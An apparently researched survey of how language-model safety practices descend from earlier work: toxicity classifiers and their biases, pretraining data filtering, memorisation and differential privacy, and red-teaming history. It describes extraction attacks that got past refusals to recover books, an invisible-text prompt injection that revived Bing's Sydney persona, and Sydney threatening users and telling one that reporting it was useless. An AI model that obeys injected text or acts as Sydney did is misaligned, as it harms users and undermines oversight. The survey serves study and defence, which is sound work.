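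The score also invites misreading. Gehman and colleagues treat it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw adjusted the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic, which is unlike any real collection. Suppose the scores are accurate on that balanced set, and that a share b of the real material is toxic. For a text with score s, the odds that it is toxic are then

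s/(1 − s) × b/(1 − b)

If 2% of texts are toxic, a text that Jigsaw's classifier scores at 0.9 has about a 16% chance of being toxic, and one that scores 0.5 has a 2% chance. A company that deleted everything above 0.5 would delete a lot of harmless text even if the classifier worked exactly as designed.

### The classifier as judge of language models

RealToxicityPrompts used Perspective, a tool from comment moderation, to test language models. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web text, 25,000 from each of four ranges of toxicity score, and cut every sentence in half. A model then wrote 25 continuations of each first half, and Perspective scored them. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for half of the harmless openings.

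They also tried several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. One was to give every word on Shutterstock's list a probability of zero, so that the same file that cleaned C4 now served as an output filter. The figures show how often at least one continuation was toxic:

| Change to GPT-2 | After toxic openings | After harmless openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48% |
| Ban the listed words | 81% | 43% |
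| Train further on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| Steer the model with a classifier as it writes | 49% | 17% |

Banning words barely helped. Further training on non-toxic text was probably the most effective method, though nearly a quarter of the harmless openings still received a toxic continuation. Steering had better results, but it was tested on only 10 continuations per opening, because each took 14 seconds to generate instead of 0.2, and the smaller sample gave it fewer chances to fail.

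Perspective was less reliable on machine text than on human text. The researchers agreed with it on 88% of a sample of web documents but only 80% of a sample from GPT-2. The method still spread, and *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a large Google language model, used the same prompts and classifier. Among 223 papers that used Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues count 61 that evaluated language models with it and 29 that used it to filter their training data. The builders of language models clearly inherited the practice, because they used the same service as newspapers.

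Using the same classifier to filter training data and evaluate the trained model hides the classifier's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly marks harmless text about gay men as toxic, the filter removes that text from the training data. The trained model then rarely writes about gay men, and Perspective gives it a better score as a result.

In 2021 two studies found such damage in the models themselves. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, by Albert Xu, Eshaan Pathak and colleagues, measured how well GPT-2 predicted different kinds of text after treatments like those in the table. Its predictions worsened more for African American English and text mentioning minorities than for other text. The study attributed this to the classifiers' training data, in which dialect and identity words correlate with the label "toxic". Two of the researchers, Suchin Gururangan and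 Maarten Sap, had earlier worked on RealToxicityPrompts, and Sap also worked on the C4 study.

Johannes Welbl, Amelia Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind reached a similar result in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. Simple measures, including filtering the training data with Perspective, greatly improved automatic toxicity scores but made the model worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. After strong filtering, human raters often disagreed when Perspective still rated a reply as toxic, so lowering the score further would have mostly suppressed false alarms.

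Perspective's scores also changed over time, because Jigsaw retrained it without version numbers. A model could therefore seem safer than its predecessor just because researchers had tested it later. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. That roughly halved the number of toxic prompts. Similar rescoring changed the ranking of 37 models on a widely used benchmark.

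Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will run until 31 December 2026, that the company won't help users move to another service, and that there is now less demand for a separate tool of this kind. In the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, users of the forum software Discourse are already recommending general language models as replacements. Once the service closes, nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements, though Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

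### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

More recent filters on training data target knowledge instead of offensive language. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material relevant to biological weapons and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They still used a word list, but only to flag documents, and then used a classifier to select which of those to remove. A list used this way can be broad without doing much harm, because a listed word alone is not enough to remove a document.

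The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the forbidden subject, far more than models whose builders had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't keep a filter running on other people's copies. However, a model that never learned a fact can still use it if it appears in the prompt or on a page the model finds by searching.

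Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) tested filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Filtering cut the model's margin over random guessing on these topics by about a third, with no significant loss in general knowledge or programming.

Kenneth Li, Yida Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that removing toxic text from training data can be counterproductive. They trained small models on C4 mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. Adding some 4chan text gave a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which the researchers could suppress during text generation with less damage to the model's other abilities. After this correction, models trained with a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic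 than equally corrected models trained on C4 alone. Schlesinger and colleagues had made a related argument about Zo, that a chatbot can't handle a subject it has never been exposed to.

The two findings are compatible because a model needs examples less for toxicity than for weapons knowledge. Any fluent model can form an insult from ordinary words, even if insults were filtered out of its training data, but it can't so easily produce the details of a laboratory procedure it hasn't seen. Whether to filter also depends on who will run the model, because Li's correction works only if the operator applies it, and someone who has downloaded the model can leave it out.

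### Filters around today's assistants

The direct successors of Zo's blocks are classifiers that check a language model's inputs and outputs. Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic described one such system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They wrote plain-language rules about which content was allowed, had a language model generate many examples of allowed and forbidden content, and trained the classifiers on these. The output classifier reads a reply as the model writes it, so it can stop the reply partway.

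In a test with 10,000 machine-written attempts to get forbidden information, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The protection raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by about 24%. A second version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each reply together with the question that prompted it. It needs much less computation and refused 0.05% of real traffic.

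The filter judges a reply in context, which Zo's blocks could not do. But a refusal rate for all traffic doesn't show who gets refused. Few people ask an assistant about viruses, so the filter could refuse a large share of biologists' legitimate questions and hardly change the average. Zo's average might have looked good too, since most teenagers never mentioned a bar mitzvah. To show whether Zo's fault is gone, a company would have to publish false refusals separately for the people who work on the filtered subjects.

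## Private and copyrighted text that models memorise

A filter for slurs or weapons knowledge isn't designed to catch an ordinary person's phone number. If the number is in the training data, a text generator may later output it to a stranger. Researchers say a model has memorised a piece of training text when its weights retain enough of the text for the model to reproduce it. In 2018, before GPT-2, a team mostly from Google and Berkeley developed a way to measure memorisation in recurrent networks. Language-model builders adopted the measurement but seldom use the strongest protection the team tested.

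### Why a model repeats a single sentence

Training raises the probability of whichever token came next in the text. Most sentences resemble thousands of others that push the weights the same way, so the network learns a general pattern. But nothing else in the data helps to predict the digits of one person's social security number, so the network can do better on that sentence only by storing the digits.

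Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed in *The Secret Sharer* that a small LSTM could memorise a single sentence from its training data. They trained it on 5 megabytes of financial news plus one added sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120". When they gave it the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the network completed the number. The sentence appeared only once in the data, though the network went through the data many times.

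This memorisation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a network trained for too long starts doing worse on new text. Stopping training at that point usually fixes overfitting, but it would not have helped in these experiments, because memorisation began during the first pass over the data and peaked just as the network was doing best on new text. Weight decay and dropout, two other standard treatments for overfitting, made no difference either. The network still produced the secret after the researchers shrank its weights to about 0.6 megabytes, roughly a third of the size of the compressed training text, so it was not simply storing a compressed copy of all its training text.

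### Planting a canary

Carlini and colleagues turned this into a test that a developer can run before release. The developer inserts a random secret, called a canary, into the training data, for example "The random number is 281265017". After training, the developer works out what probability the model gives to that sentence and to every other sentence of the same form, and ranks them from most to least likely. The result is the canary's exposure:

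exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A nine-digit number has 10⁹ possible values. If the model ranks the canary first among them, its exposure is log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits. Someone would need 500 million guesses on average to find the number without the model, but only one if they followed the model's ranking.

| Rank among a billion candidates | Exposure in bits |
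|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 |
| 500,000,000 (no better than chance) | 1.0 |

In the team's own experiment, the canary ranked first. The runner-up differed from it by one digit and received about a fifteenth of the canary's probability. The test works because it compares the canary with numbers that nobody planted. Any model gives common phrases a higher probability than odd ones, whether or not they were in its training data.

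An ordinary user may never see a secret that has high exposure. After "The random number is", the model's most likely next digit was 0, although the canary began with 2. Someone who knew the first digits or searched systematically could still recover the rest. To check that real secrets behave like planted ones, the team trained networks on individual Enron employees' emails, which a US regulator had published. They recovered three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they looked for.

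### Smart Compose and the privacy guarantee

The largest test was on Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence. Google had trained its recurrent network on the emails of millions of people and used it to make suggestions to all of them, so it could have shown one person's memorised sentence to another. Carlini and colleagues planted canaries between 1 and 10,000 times among more than a billion sequences. The rare ones had negligible exposure. A canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of 10, which ranks it in about the top thousandth of comparable phrases. That exposure is still far too low for anyone to extract the canary.

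*Gmail Smart Compose* (2019) cites these findings and reports extensive testing to ensure that the model memorised only phrases shared by several users. This is stricter than requiring a phrase to appear many times, since one person might email the same password a thousand times. For personal vocabulary, Google trained a separate small model on each user's sent mail, which could suggest that user's unusual phrases to them without offering them to anyone else.

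The team also tried differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one training example barely changes which model comes out of training. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models, the training procedure A must satisfy

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The usual method, DP-SGD, caps how far any single example can move the weights and then adds random noise. Carlini and colleagues tested it on their small financial-news model, not on Smart Compose:

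| Training | Error on new text | Exposure of the canary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.17 | 31.0 |
| Private, ε = 1,000,000,000 | 1.26 | 2.8 |
| Private, ε = 5.26 | 1.41 | 1.8 |
| Private, ε = 0.65 | 1.69 | 1.1 |

The first exposure slightly exceeds the maximum of 29.9 because the team estimated these values from a fitted curve. An ε of a billion gives no meaningful privacy guarantee, yet the attack already failed to extract the canary at that setting. Against this attack, at least, the cap and a little noise provided most of the protection. Stricter privacy settings reduced accuracy further but came with a proof that also covers attacks nobody has tried. Private training was also 10 to 100 times slower.

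### Lee Luda

The best-known leak of private text by a chatbot did not depend on memorisation. At the end of 2020, Scatter Lab, a Seoul startup, launched Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, which drew more than 750,000 users within a month. Kim (2021), in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*, reported that Lee Luda's answers contained the names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who had used another of the company's apps. That app gave dating advice based on chats that users submitted from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service.

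According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the data protection regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda on 9.4 billion of these messages from 600,000 people, without deleting or encrypting names, phone numbers or addresses. It had also built a database of 100 million messages by women in their twenties. Luda was a retrieval chatbot that picked its replies from this database, so it could send a stranger's message exactly as she had written it. A canary test would have missed this risk because it examines what a model's weights retain from training.

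Scatter Lab could have reduced the danger by cleaning the messages first, as Vinyals and Le did with their helpdesk chats. It had also posted 1,431 of the messages, along with models, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Those messages revealed 22 first names and 34 locations.

In April 2021 the regulator ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won (about $92,900), made up of a 55.5 million won surcharge and a 47.8 million won fine (Yonhap, *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach*, 2021). That is about 15 US cents for each person whose chats it had used. The apps' terms had mentioned "New Service Development", but the regulator ruled that users could not have foreseen a chatbot from those words and so had not consented. Users also sued, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a June 2025 judgment that is under appeal.

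### From GPT-2 to whole books

Some of the researchers who measured memorisation in recurrent networks carried the practice over to language models. Nicholas Carlini, Úlfar Erlingsson and Dawn Song, three of the five researchers behind *The Secret Sharer*, later worked on *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), which recovered training text from GPT-2. Carlini also worked on a 2023 study that extracted verbatim training text from ChatGPT despite its safety training. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the measure that has since become standard. A tester gives the model the first half of a 100-token passage from the training data and checks whether it produces the second half word for word. Companies use this test in the reports they publish with new models.

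Testers can run the newer test on a finished model without having planted anything in its training data. However, a passage from the web may be predictable enough for a model to complete without having seen it. The older test avoids this problem because a canary is random, so a model can't guess it.

Books provide stronger evidence of memorisation, because a model would not reproduce a chapter of a novel by chance. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that Meta's Llama 3 models had memorised some books about ten times as heavily as the researchers' worst-case estimates. A short opening passage was enough to reconstruct a heavily memorised book. Anyone can download these models and run them without an operator who could block the text.

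Ahmed and colleagues then tested four commercial products that did have safeguards. They measured how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* each one reproduced, counting only long, nearly exact stretches:

| Model | Did the researchers have to get round a refusal? | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
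| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

These figures come from single runs with different settings for each model, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Most of the experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered no more than 10% of the text, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost all of two of those books. The team told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the products at that point. All four models date from 2025, and the results don't establish how much their successors have memorised.

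### What courts have made of it

If a model can reproduce a book, its weights may count as a copy of that book. In a technical report that measures memorisation, Google's engineers added a footnote denying that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy.

In November 2025, a Munich court concluded that an OpenAI model contained reproductions of song lyrics, according to Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*. GEMA, which represents music rights holders, had brought the case against the company. Simple prompts had repeatedly produced the lyrics almost word for word, and the court ruled out coincidence. European law allows copying for text and data mining. On Open Future's reading in *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the judgment lets that exception cover training, provided the training doesn't lead to memorisation. The ruling was under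 appeal in January 2026.

An English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion, and American courts have not yet considered the question, according to Lemley and Cooper (*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, 2026). Judges in two American cases in 2025 found that training could be fair use, but Ahmed and colleagues note that neither group of plaintiffs had shown that the models could reproduce much of their work. The book experiments provide such evidence.

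Lemley (who has represented AI companies in several of these suits) and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They consider that result unsatisfying as policy. It would also give companies a reason to block the output rather than remove the memorised text from the model's weights, since a good filter alone could change the model's legal status.

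The European Union's highest court may not settle the matter soon. In November 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) advised the court on a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google. It treated the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. The remaining claim concerns articles that the Gemini chatbot fetches from the web while it answers. This can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances, according to the summary of the advice in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). As with Luda, the disputed text comes from a source outside the model's weights, so reducing memorisation would not affect it.

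### Removing duplicates

The 2018 experiments had already shown that repetition makes memorisation worse. One translation model fully memorised a canary after four insertions. Repetition matters even more with the vast datasets of language models, because the model sees most sentences only once or a few times. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi) cites earlier findings that large models almost never memorise a sequence that occurs only once.

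Removing duplicates from the training data is therefore an easy defence against memorisation. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel proposed it as a privacy measure for language models in 2022. It counts as inherited because Wallace had worked on the GPT-2 extraction with Carlini, who had also worked on the recurrent-network research.

Removing extra copies of a web page is only a partial defence, because it leaves in the thousands of other pages that quote a famous novel or song. Developers also repeat text on purpose. Google drew more heavily on some sources than on others for its Gemma 2 data, and a single document could enter the mixture up to seven times.

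### Why formal guarantees are rare

Differential privacy would limit memorisation without developers having to find the secrets first, but few have trained a whole language model with it. The main exception is Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, which *VaultGemma* (2025) describes as the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. It has one billion parameters, against 70 billion for one of the Llama models that memorised books. Google used DP-SGD, the method Carlini and colleagues had tested, with ε at most 2. In a test on about a million training passages, VaultGemma reproduced none, whereas every earlier Gemma model had reproduced some.

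The differential privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time. With ε = 2, including a sequence can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e², or about 7 (ignoring δ). If a document appears in the data seven times, the limit rises to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is hardly a restriction.

Diwan and colleagues tested this weakness with passages that occur at least five times in a public dataset. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of the same size and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. Gemma 2 2B is twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models memorise more, so private training may not account for the whole difference between them. Google's guarantee never covered repeated text, so these results are consistent with it. But models mostly memorise repeated text, so developers must also remove duplicates for the guarantee to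 provide much protection.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the noise added in private training makes training less stable, and that offsetting it takes much larger batches of examples and more computing. With a fixed amount of computing, the developer therefore has to train a much smaller model. The result is about as useful as an ordinary model from five years earlier. On a test of trivia questions, VaultGemma scored 11%, while the ordinary Gemma 3 of the same size scored 40%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of what the two models wrote about AI and got 43.2% for VaultGemma and 51.9% for Gemma 3. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so these gaps somewhat overstate how much accuracy is lost to private training.

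That drawback seems partly unavoidable. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma essentially does not retain a fact that occurs in only one sequence. The method can't distinguish a stranger's address from an obscure but useful fact, because each appears only once. Companies that sell general assistants want their models to retain the obscure facts. Google has stated the drawbacks of private training and continued to train its other Gemma models without it. The practice therefore comes closest to "set aside", though Google has not said that the drawbacks were the reason.

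Differentially private training is more practical when the sensitive text is used only for fine-tuning. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies it only while tuning an existing code-completion model on private code. Google faced a similar problem with Smart Compose. The VaultGemma team warns that this approach protects only the tuning data, and that calling such a model private can create "a false sense of security" about the data used in earlier training.

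## Red-teaming: from Tay's "critical oversight" to automated testing

A canary test measures a danger the developer has already thought of, because someone has to decide what to plant. Tay failed in a way its developers hadn't thought of, which Peter Lee called "a critical oversight for this specific attack" in his apology. Red-teaming aims to find such oversights before the public does. People or programs try to make a system misbehave, and its developers use the successful attacks to fix it.

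Language-model builders took red-teaming from computer security, and Tay gave them a reason to use it on chatbots. It is harder to apply to chatbots because no specification lists everything a chatbot shouldn't say, whereas testers can use a conventional program's specification to decide whether an attack has worked.

### Security contests and adversarial examples

Most security contests reward people for breaking software. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) described one that also rewards people for writing software that is hard to break. Teams first spend about two weeks writing a program to a published specification, such as one for a cash machine and a bank whose messages an eavesdropper must not be able to read or alter. Other teams then study the code and submit test cases that make it fail. Finally, the builders repair their programs, and all the test cases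 that one repair fixes count as a single fault.

The scoring steers breakers towards serious and well-hidden faults. A security hole earns four times as many points as an ordinary error, and teams that find the same fault share the points. The organisers seldom had to judge an attack themselves, because they had written a reference version of each program, called the oracle. They accepted a report of an ordinary error only if the oracle passed the test and the contestant's program failed it. In spring 2015, 68 teams submitted 24,796 test cases, and the oracle automatically rejected 15,314. Ruef and colleagues found that breakers who had built a working program themselves were significantly more likely to find security holes.

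The other root is research on adversarial examples. Researchers make these by slightly changing an input that a neural network classifies correctly, such as a photograph, until the network gets it wrong. The changes to a photograph can be too small to see. This is harder with text because words can't be changed by tiny amounts.

### Searching for the message that provokes abuse

He and Glass (2018), in *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, asked whether any message would lead a well-trained chatbot to abuse its user. Their chatbots were LSTMs, built much like Vinyals and Le's. They listed 1,000 hostile replies, such as "shut up", and had a program search for a user message that would make each one likely. The program changed the message one word at a time and kept the changes that helped.

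They trained chatbots on three collections of conversations: chat logs in which people got help with the Ubuntu operating system, transcribed telephone calls from the Switchboard collection, and film subtitles. The help chats and phone calls were friendly, while the subtitles contained plenty of insults.

A hostile reply counted as a hit if the model found its words as probable, on average, as those of real replies:

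(1/m) · Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ≥ T

Here x is the user's message, y₁ to yₘ are the words of the hostile reply, and T is the average that the same model gives to the words of real replies in the test data. A stricter test required every word to reach T. In both tests, the message also had to look about as natural as a real one, according to a separate model. The last column below shows how often the hostile reply came out when the chatbot chose the most probable word at each step and the message could be gibberish.

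| Training data | Average word reaches T | Every word reaches T | Most probable word at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu help chats | 49.2% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Switchboard phone calls | 19.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Film subtitles | 60.8% | 9.8% | 6.6% |

These figures are for the version of the chatbot that could refer back to each word of the message. A simpler version had slightly lower rates. To check the search, He and Glass also ran it on ordinary replies, where it usually succeeded, and on 500 strings of random common words, where it always failed.

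A model trained on friendly data could evidently still produce hostile replies. More than 70% of the hostile sentences that passed the strict test for Ubuntu appeared nowhere in the training data. One likely reply was "I will kill you", because Ubuntu users often talk about "killing" processes, meaning stopping programs. He and Glass concluded that models are trained on what to say but never on what to avoid.

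The hit rates don't show how often users would have met such replies. For the Ubuntu chatbot, T corresponds to a probability of about 2% per word. A five-word reply that just reaches T would come up about once in 17 billion attempts, counting the end-of-sentence marker as a sixth word. Any particular friendly sentence of that length and average probability would be just as rare. A hit means that the model gives a hostile reply as high a probability per word as a typical real one, which is worrying but very different from Tay's behaviour.

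### Crowdworkers against a classifier

*Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, a 2019 paper by Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook, cites Tay's shutdown as an example of what hostile users can do and credits Ruef's security contest with the strategy in its title. A 2017 workshop had already adapted the contest to language software, with researchers as builders and breakers. Dinan's team had crowdworkers do the breaking, added a repair stage, and repeated the cycle.

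Their target was a toxicity classifier, not a chatbot. They built it from BERT and trained it on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Workers then had to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier marked as safe. An offensive message was one that wouldn't be "ok to send in a friendly conversation with someone you just met online". The team collected 1,000 successful attacks, retrained the classifier on them, and had the workers attack it again. There were three rounds, and from the second on, an attack had to fool both the newest classifier and the original.

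For comparison, the team asked for another 3,000 offensive messages without giving the workers anything to fool. It scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that really are offensive) with recall (the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

| Test messages | Wikipedia comments only | Plus ordinary offensive messages | Plus attacks |
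|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from all three rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |

The column headings give the training data. The zero is by design because only messages that fooled the original classifier counted as attacks. Training on attacks made the classifier much better at catching them, but it also raised the share of flagged Wikipedia comments that were harmless from 15% to 29%.

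A word list would have missed nearly all the attacks. The team found words from Shutterstock's list of obscenities in 18% of the ordinary offensive messages but in less than 3% of the attacks. Attackers relied more on negation, figures of speech and knowledge of the world.

Workers could score up to five points in a session. Their average fell from 4.56 in the first round to 1.6 in the third as the classifier became harder to fool. The team then showed workers part of a conversation and asked for an offensive next line, and the average against the best classifier so far rose to 2.89. One worker answered somebody who preferred reading to cooking with "reading the menu doesnt count", which is harmless by itself but rude in context. The repairs had worked against the earlier type of attack, but a small change in the task made another type possible.

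### Attacking the chatbot

Dinan and colleagues had suggested trying the same cycle on systems that generate text. Emily Dinan, Jason Weston and others at Facebook did so the following year and reported the results in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2020). They argue, citing Tay, that any model that faces users has to withstand attacks. Their dataset, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains 5,784 conversations in which crowdworkers tried to goad transformer chatbots into unsafe replies.

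The team took 180 such conversations held out from training, had each chatbot write its own replies, and had three people judge each reply. BlenderBot without any safeguard replied safely 55% of the time. Adding the 2019 classifier, and changing the subject whenever it flagged something, raised this to 78.2%. A classifier trained on the new attacks raised it to 94.4%, and people found the chatbot about as engaging as before. However, the test conversations came from the same exercise as the training data, so the last figure measures resistance to familiar kinds of attack.

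Xu and colleagues also found that workers told to ask open questions about sensitive subjects were better at eliciting unsafe replies than those who swore at the bot. Workers who were good at the task were more likely to return to it. Attacks worked better later in a conversation, probably because the worker had by then learned that bot's weaknesses. Each further message multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.15, so the odds at the fourteenth message were roughly five times those at the second. The team therefore recommended test conversations long enough for a worker to find a strategy that works.

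### Language models as attackers

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind opened *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* with Lee's sentence about the critical oversight. They argued that people can write only so many tests, and that relying on human creativity alone leads to more oversights like Tay's. They had one language model write questions, a chatbot answer them, and a classifier pick out the offensive answers. The model writing the questions and the chatbot were both versions of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. The classifier was trained on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

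In the simplest version, the attacker was given a short prompt asking for a list of questions to ask someone. It wrote half a million, and 18,444 of them, or 3.7%, drew replies that the classifier labeled offensive. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for provoking such replies, with a KL penalty to keep its questions varied. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of the questions succeeded, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", such as asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by Facebook's paid workers.

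Automated and human testing found different failures. Of the human attackers' opening questions, 36% were offensive, compared with 2.3% of the half million generated automatically. Automated testing was therefore better at finding innocent questions that led to offensive answers. With other prompts and checks, it also showed that the chatbot leaked text from its training data and gave out real telephone numbers as its own.

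The count of 18,444 depends on a classifier whose judgments were too numerous to check by hand. If it wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless replies, almost 5,000 of the failures would be false alarms. The attacker also misses some kinds of input. In the main experiment, the team kept only texts with a question mark, which would have excluded a command like Tay's "repeat after me". Someone could easily have asked the attacker for commands as well, but would have had to think of it first. Perez and colleagues said the method wouldn't find every critical oversight and recommended it as a supplement to human testers.

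For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on models with up to 52 billion parameters. At every turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices, including those from failed attacks, to train a preference model, which scores replies by how harmless and helpful they are. It then used the preference model to make its chatbots safer.

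Models tuned with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew larger, whereas the other types showed no such trend. The most resistant models generated 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful, but they tended to stay harmless by being evasive. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Relying on a few skilled attackers is an efficient way to collect attacks, but it makes the data a poor sample of what a large and varied public will try.

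Ganguli and colleagues also interviewed "trust and safety" professionals, who deal with abuse on social media and other online platforms, about how to protect workers who spend hours on disturbing material. Following their advice, the team warned workers about the content and let them choose subjects they could tolerate.

Red-teaming's path to language models is well documented. Facebook's team adapted a named security contest, treating Tay as a warning, and some of the same people moved on from classifiers to chatbots. DeepMind trained its classifier on Facebook's data and said it wanted fewer oversights like Tay's. Anthropic's team cites all three earlier studies, and Ethan Perez also worked on its paper. Red-teaming counts as an inherited lesson, although the procedure itself comes from computer security.

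### Microsoft's red team and Bing's "Sydney"

Microsoft, which had made the original oversight with Tay, founded an AI red team in 2018. The team first worked on classical machine-learning models, not chatbots. No known document ties its founding to Tay, and the company's security staff had good reason to extend their usual methods to AI without that example. The present evidence suggests that Microsoft rediscovered the lesson through computer security.

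On 7 February 2023 Microsoft launched a chat mode for its search engine Bing, built on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft had instructed the chatbot not to reveal its codename, Sydney. The company had been testing earlier chatbots under that name in India since late 2020. In November 2022, a user of the trial version posted on Microsoft's support forum what appeared to be an exchange with the chatbot. In it, when the user wanted to report the chatbot's behaviour, it replied that this was useless and nobody would listen.

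Within a day of the launch, a user got the chatbot to disclose its hidden instructions. It threatened other users. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of *The New York Times*, it declared its love for him and insisted that he did not love his wife. Microsoft said that long sessions can confuse the model and lead it to answer in a tone the company had not intended. Ten days after launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and made the chatbot end them if anyone asked about its feelings. Many users complained that this made Bing useless, and Microsoft later raised the limit in steps to 30 turns.

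A turn limit clears the earlier conversation before it can shape many more replies, but it doesn't block text from other sources. One website brought back the Sydney persona with a message in invisible text, which the chatbot read along with the rest of the page and followed instead of Microsoft's instructions.

Researchers had published warnings about long conversations. Facebook's team found in 2020 that unsafe replies become more likely as a conversation goes on. In 2022 Perez and colleagues found that one offensive reply tends to lead to another, and advised ending such conversations as early as possible. Microsoft introduced its turn limit, which did roughly that, only after the failures.

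Yet the field's own tests were short. Facebook's conversations usually ran to 14 messages, or seven exchanges. In *LaMDA* (2022), testers of Google's chatbot were told to have five to ten exchanges, and to stop after five if they had already received an unsafe reply. Most of Anthropic's conversations had between one and four turns. Short conversations make sense when a company pays by the conversation and wants many different attacks, but these tests would not have shown how a chatbot behaves more than an hour into a conversation.

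Bing comes close to being a case where the lesson about long conversations was forgotten, but there is no proof that Microsoft failed to test them. The company had a red team and had run public trials, but it is not publicly known how long its testers talked to the chatbot before launch. The forum post suggests a simpler failure, that Microsoft launched the chatbot even though a user had already described the problem.

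By 2026, safety testing routinely covered attacks spread over several turns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, has one section on fixed jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) and another on jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation. It also includes evaluations by two outside testers, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI reports that it tested the model with difficult requests from real users and attacks by human red-teamers, and that GPT-6 Astra handled them more safely than its predecessor.

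### What counts as a successful attack

Developers and researchers usually summarize such tests with the attack success rate, the share of attempts judged successful. The security contest used an oracle to judge success. Tests of language models may instead use a list of typical refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model, and these methods often give different results.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left it to the program that did the judging.

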